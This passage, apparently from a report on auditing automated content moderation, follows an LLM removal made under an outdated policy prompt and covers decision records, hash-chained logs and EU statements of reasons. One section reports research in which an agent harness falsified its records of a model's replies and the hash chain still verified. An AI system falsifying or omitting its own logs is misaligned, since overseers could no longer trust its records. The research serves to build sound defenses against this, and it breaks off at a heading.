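| Policy in force | Hate speech policy, version 7, since September 1, 2026 |
| Policy in the prompt | Version 6, full text attached |
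| Model and prompt | Rented model, June 2026 release; prompt template 31, full text attached |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, one run, no fixed seed |
| Raw output | "Remove. Listed slur directed at a person, clause 4.2. The policy has no exception for quotations." |
| Cited clause | 4.2: remove posts that contain a listed slur directed at a person |
| Confidence and threshold | 0.94; the platform removes without human review from 0.90 |
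| Adopted by | Enforcement rule 12, automatically; no person saw the post |
| Action and scope | Removed in all countries on September 14, 2026, at 09:12, with no end date; no penalty for the account |
| Limits | No finding that the post is illegal or that its author meant to insult anyone |
| Conditions | Clause 4.2 is in force as quoted; the post is unchanged |
| Appeal | In-app form, answered by a person; grounds include missing context, a misread post and an outdated rule |
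| Later record | September 17: a reviewer restores the post under clause 4.3 of version 7, which permits quoting a slur to report abuse |

The seed is the number that starts the model's random choices, so a fixed seed makes a run easier to repeat. The reviewer's reversal is a separate record linked to the original decision. If the reviewer had overwritten the original, nobody could later find out what went wrong.

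Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses. He tests each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine, and keeps it if a reader couldn't put that record to all four uses. The table lists the ten answers for the removal on September 14.

| Question | Needed to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The classifier flagged the post as hate speech |
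| Why was this not already settled? | explain, bound | The classifier can't recognise quotations |
| On what material did the decision rest? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The text of the post alone |
| Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | Enforcement rule 12, which adopted the model's verdict |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Clause 4.2 of version 6, with no exception for quotations |
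| What status resulted, where and for how long? | all four | Removed everywhere, with no end date |
| What does the status not establish? | bound | That the post is illegal or its author hateful |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | bound, challenge | Clause 4.2 is in force as quoted, and the post is unchanged |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | re-derive | By applying the clause to the text, yes; by rerunning the model, perhaps with a different result |
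| Where and on what grounds can anyone challenge it? | challenge | By appeal to a person, on any of the listed grounds |

The answers about the rule and about what must stay true show the error. The removal depended on clause 4.2 being in force as quoted, but version 7 had replaced version 6 two weeks earlier and added an exception for people who report abuse. Somebody had updated the public policy but forgotten to update the prompt. The model applied the text it was given, and the removal was defensible under that text.

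Because the record shows that the prompt contained outdated policy text, the platform can correct the prompt and search for every removal that used template 31 after September 1, including those that were never appealed. A reviewer with less information would probably have blamed the model, since models often confuse counterspeech with the speech it opposes and the raw output contradicts the current policy by denying that an exception exists. That reviewer might have recommended a better model or a higher threshold. A better model would have read the same outdated text, and a higher threshold would have helped only by sending the post to a person. If the prompt had contained version 7, the same removal would have suggested that the model misread the policy.

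The mistake is visible only because the record has separate fields for the policy in force and the policy in the prompt. Many designers would provide a single "policy version" field and let the software fill it with the current number. The entry would then have read "7", and nobody reading the record could have seen the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues want records to capture this difference between what should happen and what did happen.

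The raw output also needs clear labelling. Brandes treats a model's output as part of the evidence and asks for a separate statement of who or what adopted it, and under which rule. Without that separation, readers could easily mistake the reason a model gives for the cause of its verdict. The record can show that the model cited clause 4.2, but it can't establish that clause 4.2 produced the verdict, because the stated reason may not reflect how the model reached it. Labelling that reason "reason for removal" would therefore overstate what the platform knows.

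### What software can check

Brandes separates four properties of a record:

- *Conformance* concerns form. The required fields exist, they aren't empty and they don't contradict each other. Software can check this.
- *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use. A person has to read them to judge this.
- *Fidelity* means that the record is true. Checking it requires evidence from outside the record, such as a log that the decision-maker didn't write.
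- *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

A record is *sufficient* if it is adequate and faithful, whether or not the decision was right. The record of the woman's post is sufficient, even though removing the post was wrong.

To test how well software can detect defects in records, Brandes wrote three fictional records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a register of clinical trials. From these he made 164 damaged versions with one defect each. He then ran *schema validation*, which compares a record with a formal description of its fields. It rejected all 51 records that lacked a required property and none of the other 113. Of those, 60 had an empty answer to one of the ten questions, 23 lacked a field needed for their subject area and 30 had parts that didn't fit together, such as a record date ninety days after the decision.

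Three further checks caught the rest, but Brandes had designed both the defects and the checks. As he points out, a different mix of defects would have given a different total, so 51 out of 164 is not an estimate of how often validation catches faults in real records.

One example from the study proves that a faulty record can pass validation. Brandes emptied every field that the schema allowed him to empty, and the record was still valid even though it named no claim, rule, reason or route of appeal. A platform that reports that all its records validate may therefore be saying very little about them.

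A filled field can be almost as useless as an empty one. The format's five sample records passed all four checks, but their sections on how to challenge a decision were identical, even though one record concerned a disputed label and another the admission of a piece of software. Standard text like this is much easier to detect by comparing many records than by reading one. A platform could search its records for identical justifications and send a sample to a person to review.

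Brandes also falsified a record by changing a dissenting vote to agreement and calling the result unanimous. The falsified record passed every check and would have convinced a reader too. No list of fields can therefore solve the problems of tampering and omission.

In another test record, which was truthful, a system had applied a rule to a case it didn't cover. This record also passed the general checks, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence. Brandes notes that a software check written for that rule could also have caught the mistake. Similarly, a single line of code that stopped the system if the policy version in the prompt differed from the one in force would have prevented the removal of the woman's post.

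### What open moderation tools record

Companies such as Meta don't publish the format of their internal records, but anyone can inspect some moderation tools. ROOST, which develops free safety software, publishes Coop, a tool that applies a platform's rules automatically and sends other cases to reviewers. ROOST's *Handling Actions* lists what Coop sends to the platform when it acts on a post. Bluesky uses a tool called Ozone for moderation decisions, and pub.dev's *toolsOzoneModerationDefs top-level constant* reproduces Ozone's format for events.

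| Information | Coop's messages | Ozone's events |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted | Moderator's email address, absent for automated actions | Account that created the event; name of the tool, optional |
| Rule | Policy number, name and penalty level | Up to five policy names or keywords, optional |
| Policy version, model and prompt | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Reason | Moderator's note, optional | Comment, optional |
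| Scope | Follows from the type of action | Duration, services affected and strikes, all optional |
| Result of an appeal | "ACCEPT" or "REJECT" | Comment, optional |

From these standard fields alone, the reviewer of the woman's post would learn that software had removed it under a hate speech policy, but not that the prompt was outdated. Coop's message can also carry custom data, and Ozone accepts any additional information about the tool that acted. A platform could record the model, the prompt version and the policy version there, but neither format requires it.

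Ozone requires moderators to enter a comment of at least one character when they override an age check, delete age-check data or revoke an account's login credentials, but they can leave the comment blank when they take down a post. In Coop, a platform can require moderators to choose a policy reason before acting, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*.

Coop's messages are meant to tell the platform what to do, so it would be unfair to judge Coop by them alone. ROOST's *Architecture* describes separate database tables for the items submitted, the model scores, the rules that ran, the actions that followed and the history of changes to rules. A skilled engineer could probably reconstruct much of a decision by combining these tables, but the person reviewing an appeal isn't usually such an engineer. According to ROOST, the reviewer's screen shows the post, the original decision, the policies cited,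 the user's reasons and any context the platform chose to add. ROOST's *Appeal API* makes the policies and the user's reasons optional, so these may be missing.

The phrase "complete audit trails" in ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* is best read as a claim that the tool logs every action, not that every entry contains the grounds for the decision. The next features planned in ROOST's *Project Roadmap* for the second half of 2026 include golden sets and sampling of automated actions, with tests of policy changes on past data to follow later. Such tests would be another use for good records, since a platform can try out a new rule on old cases only if it has kept what the model saw at the time.

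### Repeating the decision

Even a full record may not allow anyone to rerun the model. If a platform rents its model from another company, that company can withdraw the version that made the decision or change it without changing its name. ROOST's *User Guide* describes how Coop can take scores from outside services run by Google, OpenAI and Zentropi. The platform has no copy of the models behind these services. With downloadable models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, the platform can archive the exact files, though it would also need to keep the software that ran them.

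Random sampling can also make a single rerun come out differently, as with the repeated audits at Reddit, even if the record is accurate in every detail. A reviewer would learn much more from twenty reruns, because a split of, say, fourteen to six would show that the post was a borderline case for this model. A fixed seed helps, but it doesn't guarantee the same output on different hardware, where tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks.

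Brandes accepts such limits as long as the record states them. A reader who knows that part of a decision can't be repeated is better off than one who assumes it can. He also uses "re-deriving" a decision to mean something broader than running the same software again. In the woman's case, even if the model no longer exists, a person who has the post and both versions of the policy can apply each version and see that only the old one leads to removal.

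Losing the content does more damage than losing the model, because it rules out both methods. If Ozone can no longer find a post, the only thing its format requires in the detailed view of the event is the post's address. Bluesky may hold a copy elsewhere, but a platform that relies on a link to the live post loses its main evidence as soon as the author deletes the post. A digital fingerprint of the text can confirm that a screenshot supplied by the author shows the original wording, but it can't restore wording that nobody has kept. The record therefore needs its own copy of what the model received, even though this is the part that the post's author is most likely to want erased.

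## Keeping the audit trail complete and trustworthy

A platform can fill in every field of a decision record and still record something untrue. Brandes examined 25 entries from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. In one, the platform admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision instead so that it could upload the form. Another had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts of the case. A platform could also falsify a record deliberately. In the record of the woman's post about the man on the bus, it could change the policy version in the prompt from 6 to 7 to hide that the prompt was outdated.

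### How a hash chain works

An *append-only log* accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever controls the software can switch that rule off, so designers add a way to detect changes. They use a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

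fingerprint of entry 2 = hash(text of entry 2 + fingerprint of entry 1)

The woman's case could produce these three entries. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 14: post removed; policy in the prompt: version 6 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | September 15: author appeals | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | September 17: reviewer restores the post | b093 | 4fd8 |

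Suppose an employee changes "version 6" to "version 7" in entry 1. The entry's fingerprint becomes e52a, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. The employee can repair it by recomputing all three fingerprints, which takes a fraction of a second. The chain is consistent again, but it ends in 91b7 instead of 4fd8. Only someone who kept a copy of 4fd8, called a *checkpoint*, can detect the change. The checkpoint has to be stored where the platform can't alter it.

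A *digital signature* on each entry proves that it came from someone with the platform's secret key. This stops an intruder without the key from forging entries, but the platform can still rewrite the chain and sign the new version.

To create the checkpoint, the platform sends 4fd8 to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the date and never sees the post. If the platform rewrites the chain in December, it can't get a September timestamp for the new version. But it could have kept two chains from the start, timestamped both and shown each auditor a different one, so auditors need to compare their checkpoints.

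Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to recompute every entry. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. In an example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, software hashes four records, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes those two results into a single "tree head". To prove that record 1 is in the tree, a platform supplies record 1, the fingerprint of record 2 and the joint fingerprint of records 3 and 4. Anyone can compute the tree head from these and compare it with a checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 3.8 billion records needs 32 fingerprints, or about a kilobyte. The woman could therefore check that her record was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

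*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree of this kind for logs whose operator may be dishonest. Auditors repeatedly ask the operator to prove that old entries are still there and that the current log extends the one they saw before. Speed is not an obstacle, since the 2009 software recorded more than 1,750 events a second, while the EU's database received about 245 statements a second (3.8 billion in 180 days, according to the European Commission). However, the design protects only entries made before the operator became dishonest, and outsiders may not know when that was.

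### Intact but incomplete

All of these methods protect a log's *integrity*, meaning nobody has changed the entries since they were made. They don't establish its *completeness*, meaning every decision is in it, or that any entry is true. A removal that the platform never logs leaves no gap in the chain, and if the platform's software wrongly records "version 7" from the start, the chain preserves the error.

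Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to complete programming tasks. The program that runs such an agent also records what the agent did. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one of these programs and made the program falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, but the hash chain verified in all 28.

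Omissions also happen by accident. Another program, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply, asked again and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost content in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Moderation software could easily do the same. If it expects a single word and a model answers "keep, unless the seller is real", it may ask again and log only the second answer, "remove", which would make the case look clear.

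Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside record. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, and 5% of the untouched originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no method of analysis can make up for the missing outside record. The argument applies, for example, to a platform that says a person approved every account suspension in March. In one possible history, the platform suspended three accounts, a person approved each suspension, and the log lists all three. In another, it also suspended a fourth account without approval and left that suspension out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any method that uses only the log must give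 the same answer in both histories. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the missing suspension affects neither.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. If it also invented actions, the log would be even less reliable.

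Even an incomplete log can disprove a platform's claim that every suspension was approved, because one suspension shown to lack approval is enough. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) apply similar reasoning to appeals, where reversals can show that a platform missed its accuracy target but not that it met it. Suppose a platform promises that at most 1% of its 100,000 removals are wrong, which allows 1,000 mistakes. If it reversed 1,400 removals on appeal, using the same evidence it had when it removed the posts, it missed its target. If it reversed 600, it may or may not have met the target, because many users whose posts were wrongly removed never appeal.

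### Records in other hands

The remedy is to compare the log with a record that the platform can't change. Any decision found only in the outside record is missing from the log, and any found only in the log may be invented. Dai and colleagues made this comparison using a separate program that recorded everything passing between the agent and the model. In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms in 84 unaltered records.

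For a moderation decision, three outside records are the most obvious candidates.

| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of removal | Platform | User | Removals missing from the log; reasons changed later | Actions without a notice |
| Entry in the EU database | Platform | European Commission | Entries changed or deleted after submission | Decisions never submitted |
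| Log of model requests | Vendor | Vendor | Missing or altered model answers | What the platform did with the answer |

The platform writes two of these records itself. They make it harder to change the account later, but both can contain the same omission or false reason from the start, so comparing them only tests whether they agree.

Even that test turns up large discrepancies. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the EU database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, not counting ads, but the database contained only 0.17 million. Different labels can explain only a small part of this gap, because all of YouTube's other entries, apart from ads, total fewer than 3 million, judging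 by the shares given in the paper. X reported 20.87 million such actions, and the database had none under that heading. The comparison shows that the two sources conflict, but not which one is wrong. EU auditors must check transparency reports for "material" errors and omissions, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that the rules don't define "material".

Notices are most useful in bulk. An auditor might collect them from 500 users and check each removal against the log. If ten are missing, the log is incomplete. If none are missing, the log could still omit other removals, but if the users were a random sample, it probably lacks fewer than 0.6% of the removals that led to a notice. In practice the users would be volunteers, so the missing share could be higher.

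The vendor's log is the only one of the three not written by the platform. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 requests and answers, and all matched their own record exactly. For the blue tablets, such a log could prove that the model answered "keep" and that the platform changed the answer. But if the platform had sent the model only the first sentence of the caption, the vendor's log would contain only that sentence too, and the full caption would have to come from the youth worker. A platform that runs its own model has no vendor's log, so Meta's reported switch from Gemini to Muse Spark would remove this check.

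*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes how Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions as a log that anyone can audit. Outsiders who copy the log can detect later changes to the entries they copied, but Bluesky could still leave a decision out.

### How staff react to record-keeping

People supply part of every audit trail, and they know that others may read it. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems in many industries. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the change positive. Some reported that colleagues now documented their work more carefully.

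However, 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues "performing mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also warn that employees may time entries to their advantage, leave things out or falsify records, but they don't say how often this happens. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so the survey can't show how common such behaviour is among content moderators.

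A hash-chained log would have helped in that case by keeping the original values, the changes and the reversals. But it can't stop people from misrepresenting a decision when they first record it. They are more tempted to do so if managers use the same records to grade staff, and 47% of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. A reviewer whose score drops with every overturned verdict has a reason to describe a doubtful removal as a clear one.

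### Storage, erasure and secrecy

Storage is a smaller problem than one might expect from the number of decisions. According to the European Commission, the 3.12 million statements the EU database received on one day in 2023 took up 3.14 gigabytes, or about a kilobyte each. At that size, 3.8 billion statements would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Full decision records are larger. Copying a policy as long as Meta's into 3.8 billion records would take roughly 600 terabytes, but the platform can avoid this by storing each version of the policy once and putting only its fingerprint in the records. Photographs and videos take up far more space, and so would a record for each of the hundreds of billions of posts that stay up. Keeping records for a random sample of those posts is more realistic.

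Privacy is harder to reconcile with a permanent log. EU data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as legal claims. The woman may want the platform to delete her post, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the platform keeps the post in a separate store and only its fingerprint in the chain, it can delete the post and the chain will still verify. For short texts, it should add a random number before hashing and delete that number along with the post, because otherwise someone could guess the wording and confirm the guess by hashing it. It also needs to log the deletion so that an auditor can distinguish erasure from a cover-up.

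An audit trail can't always include the content that was moderated. In many countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, with narrow exceptions that let platforms report them. The platform may end up with only a fingerprint of the image, a label and the time of the report. These records are enough to prove a match with a known image, but not to review a model's judgement of a new one. If the model mistook a medical photograph that a parent took of their child for abuse, only someone who still had lawful access to the picture could check the decision.

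Publishing the full record of the woman's post would also help people evade detection, because it includes the removal threshold and the fact that a listed slur triggered the check. The European Commission says very large platforms may leave confidential or security-sensitive details out of the risk reports they publish under EU law, but must justify each redaction to regulators. A Merkle tree helps here too, because the platform can publish the tree head, which reveals nothing about the records, and later give an auditor selected records with proof that they are unchanged.

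### Keeping less over time

Tiered retention means making data less accessible, or deleting more of it, as it ages. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each statement in the EU database is searchable for 180 days and downloadable for 540, then goes into cold storage. The public dashboard covers five years of totals. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* now lists five years for downloads as well.

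A platform could keep the post and the full prompt while an appeal is possible, then keep only their fingerprints, the verdict, and the versions of the model and policy. It could keep a random sample of complete records for longer, under stricter access, as long as it picks the sample before anyone knows which decisions will cause trouble. Users could see their own cases, auditors could see complete records, and the public could see totals.

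This limits the harm from leaks but makes some mistakes impossible to correct. If the platform had discovered the outdated prompt a year later, it could still have listed every removal that used template 31, but without the posts it could not have told which authors were reporting abuse and which were committing it.

Comparisons with outside records also have to happen before either copy is lost. If a vendor deletes its logs after a month, an auditor who arrives after a year can't use them. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the two sets of records routinely and having the outside party keep only the fields needed for the comparison.

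## Statements of reasons: the user's notice and the EU's public database

The woman who posted about the man on the bus will probably never see the platform's decision record, but she gets a message saying that her post was removed and, if the platform does this properly, why. The EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), calls this message a *statement of reasons* and sets out what it must contain. Online platforms must also send a version of each statement to the EU's public database.

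### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the DSA covers all hosting services, meaning services that store material for their users, from social networks to web hosts. They owe the user a statement when they remove content, make it less visible, cut off its earnings or suspend an account because they consider the content illegal or contrary to their own terms. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces part of the law, and the summary by Brandes give the required contents:

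- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it applies to and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the content or the service found it on its own initiative;
- where applicable, the use of automated means, both to find the content and to decide about it;
- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and why the content falls under it;
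- clear and user-friendly information about how to challenge the decision.

A statement of reasons must disclose automation whenever a language model finds a post or decides what happens to it. But the rule refers only to "automated means", so a platform may be able to comply by telling the user that it used automated tools, without saying whether a word list or a language model judged the post.

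The law is also vague about detail, requiring a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this standard has no benchmark, so platforms decide for themselves how much to say. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, argued in a complaint against Facebook, *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that the statement must identify which aspect of the content is at issue and give enough facts for the user to judge whether to contest the decision. This is one party's argument, not a ruling. If it is right, "Your post violates our hate speech policy" is not enough, because the woman can't tell from it whether the platform objects to the slur, to her account of the man or to something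 else.

### Notices drafted by a language model

Platforms issue more than 20 million of these statements a day, so people can't write them individually. Earlier research reviewed by Ranucci and colleagues found that most of the free text is formulaic. A language model could do better by writing a notice about the particular post from the decision record. The table shows what an accurate notice to the woman might contain and how a model could get each part wrong.

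| Part of the notice | Accurate text | Plausible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | We removed your post in all countries on September 14. The removal has no end date. | "We have limited the reach of your post." |
| Facts | Our software found a slur from our list in your post. Nobody had reported it. | "You used a slur to attack another user." |
| Automation | Software found your post and decided to remove it. No person looked at it. | "Our team has reviewed your post." |
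| Rule and reason | Clause 4.2 forbids a listed slur directed at a person. | A clause that doesn't exist, or the wording of another version |
| Appeal | You can appeal in the app, and a person will answer. | A link to the general help page |

A model can easily produce "Our team has reviewed your post" because it is a stock customer service phrase. Here it would be false about something the law specifically covers.

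The mistake about the facts is harder to prevent. The model that judged the post wrote that the post contained a slur directed at a person, and a second model could easily turn this into an accusation against the author. If the second model receives the record without the post, it cannot detect that the author was quoting someone else.

The notice can misstate the rule because the platform removed the post under version 6 of its policy after version 7 had taken effect. A drafting model that looks up the current policy will find the exception for people who report abuse, but because its task is to explain a removal, it may leave the exception out, and the notice will look sound. If the notice instead quotes the version 6 clause word for word and names the version, the woman whose post was removed can compare it with the published rules and find the platform's error.

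A platform can avoid most of these mistakes by having ordinary software copy from the record the restriction, the dates, the use of automation and the route of appeal. The model then writes only the sentences that explain how the rule applies to the post, and software checks any quotation from the policy.

Ranucci and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Aspromonte and colleagues that retrieves sections of a platform's terms and has a language model use them to explain existing statements. But the retrieved sections may be too vague to explain much. Eßer and Spanakis, whose work Ranucci and colleagues also describe, matched TikTok's statements with clauses of its terms, annotated 100 of them by hand, and found that both the statements and the clauses were often so broad that they worked as catch-alls.

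In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) retrieved the views of affected people instead of rules. They asked 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities for examples of insensitive speech and why it hurt, and collected 132 annotated cases. GPT-4 then wrote feedback on posts with and without these cases, and having them made its feedback more accurate in context. Fifteen people from minority and majority communities judged how useful the feedback was, and their answers varied with ethnicity but not with religion. The group was far too small to show how much notices should vary between audiences, but the difference in answers is a reason to test notices on more than one audience.

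### How users react to explanations

The basic case for giving reasons comes from two 2019 Reddit studies, which *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) summarises. In a survey of 907 users whose posts had been removed, 18% considered the removal appropriate, 37% said they didn't understand it and 29% were frustrated. Users who knew the rules or had received a reason were more likely to consider the removal fair. The other study found that explanations helped guide users' later behaviour, and that it made no significant difference whether a person or a bot supplied them. But referring users to the rules may not be enough. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues in which sending people to general community guidelines reduced their sense of fairness, while a transparent explanation improved trust.

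Zhou and colleagues examined what Reddit users did after 11.8 million removal messages between 2021 and 2025. They scored each user from 0 to 1 on three outcomes. *Self-censorship* is high if the user's posting falls to less than about a sixth of its earlier level. *Resistance* is high if moderators repeatedly act against the user's later posts. *Compliance* is high if neither applies, so the user continues to post without repeated action by moderators.

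Users who heard from a bot complied most and withdrew least. Their average self-censorship score was 0.072 lower than that of users who heard from an individual moderator, and 0.085 lower than for those who heard from a shared moderator account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally. For scale, a user whose posting doesn't change scores 0.065 under their formula.

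Bots and people send messages about different things, which weakens the comparison. In the study, about 55% of the bots' messages concerned account requirements, such as a minimum age or score for new accounts, compared with 18% for shared moderator accounts and 15% for individual ones. Someone whose account is too new can wait, and has little reason to feel judged. Bots also had an advantage within each type of violation, which partly answers this objection, but they may still handle the clearest cases of each type. The study identified bots by "bot" or "auto" in the username, so its results don't show whether any of them used a language model.

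The results on wording are more relevant to notices that a model writes. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, particularly after harmful or illegal content, while warm messages and messages that explained causes were associated with fewer. Language models tend to write long, warm text, so their usual style combines a feature that looks harmful with one that looks helpful. However, moderators may write longer messages to people they already expect to offend again. Resistance was close to zero for most users in every group, so these associations depend on a minority of users.

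### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

Explanations can also make users accept decisions they should contest. If a fluent notice convinces a user that quoting a slur is always forbidden, she won't appeal, and the platform won't learn of its mistake.

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), people labelled tweets as hateful or not, first without an explanation and then with one written by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. After reading arguments that a tweet was hateful, they mislabelled more harmless tweets as hateful. Explanations that only supplied context also led some people to mislabel harmless tweets as hateful, or hateful ones as harmless. The researchers had hoped that arguments for both answers would help people judge, but these explanations were much longer, and readers seemed to take in only part of them. Newer models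 make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 but also write more convincingly, so it is hard to predict whether their explanations would do less harm overall.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a better version of the two-sided approach. They showed 450 participants a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German law, and asked them to report the illegal ones under the right legal provision. One group worked alone. Another saw a single provision suggested by the AI, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each participant with AI help, the advice was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The wrong advice named a provision that was closely related, too broad or unrelated to the case.

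When the advice was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their errors were also closer to the correct provision. The single suggestion let participants decide faster when it was right, but it didn't improve the reasons they wrote in their own words, and sometimes made those reasons worse than the ones written by people with no help.

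A removal notice resembles the single suggestion, since it cites one rule and gives reasons for applying it. But the participants in both experiments were judging other people's posts. A user whose own post was removed knows what it meant and has a motive to disagree, which should make a wrong explanation less persuasive. However, the user may not know that the rule has an exception, and a one-sided notice would not include it.

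Platforms could adopt part of the two-sided design by naming the exceptions closest to the case. The woman's notice might add: "You may quote a slur to report abuse. If you did this, please tell us in your appeal." These two sentences would tell her what to write. They would also tell people who meant the slur as an insult what to claim, so the reviewer would still have to read the post.

### The public database

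The duty to submit statements to the database is narrower than the duty to notify users. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only online platforms submit them, meaning services that spread their users' material to the public, such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces. A web host that takes down a customer's page must give the customer a statement but doesn't have to send it to the Commission.

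The largest platforms began submitting statements in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) reports that the eight largest social media platforms alone sent 353 million in the first 100 days. Brandes noted that the database listed 4,703,188,975 statements on November 16, 2026. Statements stay searchable for only 180 days, so this is probably a six-month count, or about 26 million a day.

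Most statements of reasons in the EU's database have little to do with speech. Google Shopping files the large majority, almost all about product listings that don't belong on the service, according to a data blog, *dsa statements of reasons*. Totals for the whole database therefore mostly describe online shopping, and anyone interested in social media has to select the platforms individually.

Each statement has up to 35 attributes. For some, such as the type of content, the restriction or the countries affected, the platform chooses from a list. For others it writes free text, with up to 5,000 characters for the facts and 2,000 for why the content was illegal or broke the terms. There is no attribute for the content itself, and the free text must not contain personal data. The explanation can still be specific, since a sentence like "The post contains a slur from our list" doesn't identify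 anyone.

One attribute, the *decision ground*, records whether the platform considers the content illegal or a violation of its own terms. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms, but in places they apply this figure to a different attribute, the catch-all category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A platform can give its terms as the ground for removing a drug offer and still file it under prohibited products. The estimate makes sense only for the ground, because it contrasts contract terms with legal provisions.

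The 99.8% figure means that the database is almost entirely a record of companies enforcing their own rules, but some of the restricted content may also have been illegal. A platform can remove illegal content under its terms without having to decide whether it breaks each country's laws, and it may leave blank the attribute that indicates whether the content was also illegal.

### What the automation fields record

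The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two required attributes about automation. The platform answers "Yes" or "No" on whether it detected the content automatically, and describes the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The table applies these options to different ways the platform could have removed the post about the blue tablets.

| What happened | Automated detection | Automated decision |
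|---|---|---|
| A keyword filter finds the word "strip" next to a price and deletes the post | Yes | Fully |
| A language model reads the post and the platform deletes it without review | Yes | Fully |
| A user reports the post and a language model decides | No | Fully |
| A language model recommends removal and a reviewer confirms it | Yes | Partially |

The keyword filter and the language model produce the same entry in these fields, so a reader can't tell which one was used. A platform could name its tool in the free text, but there is no attribute for it. "Partially automated" also covers both decisions by a reviewer who studies the post and decisions by one who approves the model's recommendation after two seconds.

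The database therefore can't show how far language models have spread in moderation. If a platform replaces an older classifier with a language model, both fields stay the same. If a language model replaces a human reviewer, more decisions should appear as fully automated, but replacing the reviewer with any other software would have the same effect. According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 43% of decisions were fully automated in the 180 days before September 2026, a figure that combines all platforms, from social media to shops, and every kind of software.

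Automation was already common before platforms announced their move to language models. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight very large platforms submitted between September 2023 and January 2024. The vast majority of decisions were automated, and 99% applied in the same way across the European Economic Area.

Platforms also fill in these fields themselves, and their answers can conflict with what they report elsewhere. Papaevangelou and Votta describe earlier findings that X declared all its moderation to be manual in its statements while acknowledging automated tools in its transparency reports. They also criticise the fact that platforms don't have to report the content's language. Without that information, nobody can use the database to check whether automated removals are more common in, say, Greek than in English.

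Adding an attribute for the type of tool, with values such as "hash match", "keyword filter", "classifier" and "language model", would solve the first problem with little effort, but it would not prevent inaccurate answers. Platforms could also add the model's name and version, which they already need for their own records.

### Categories that overlap

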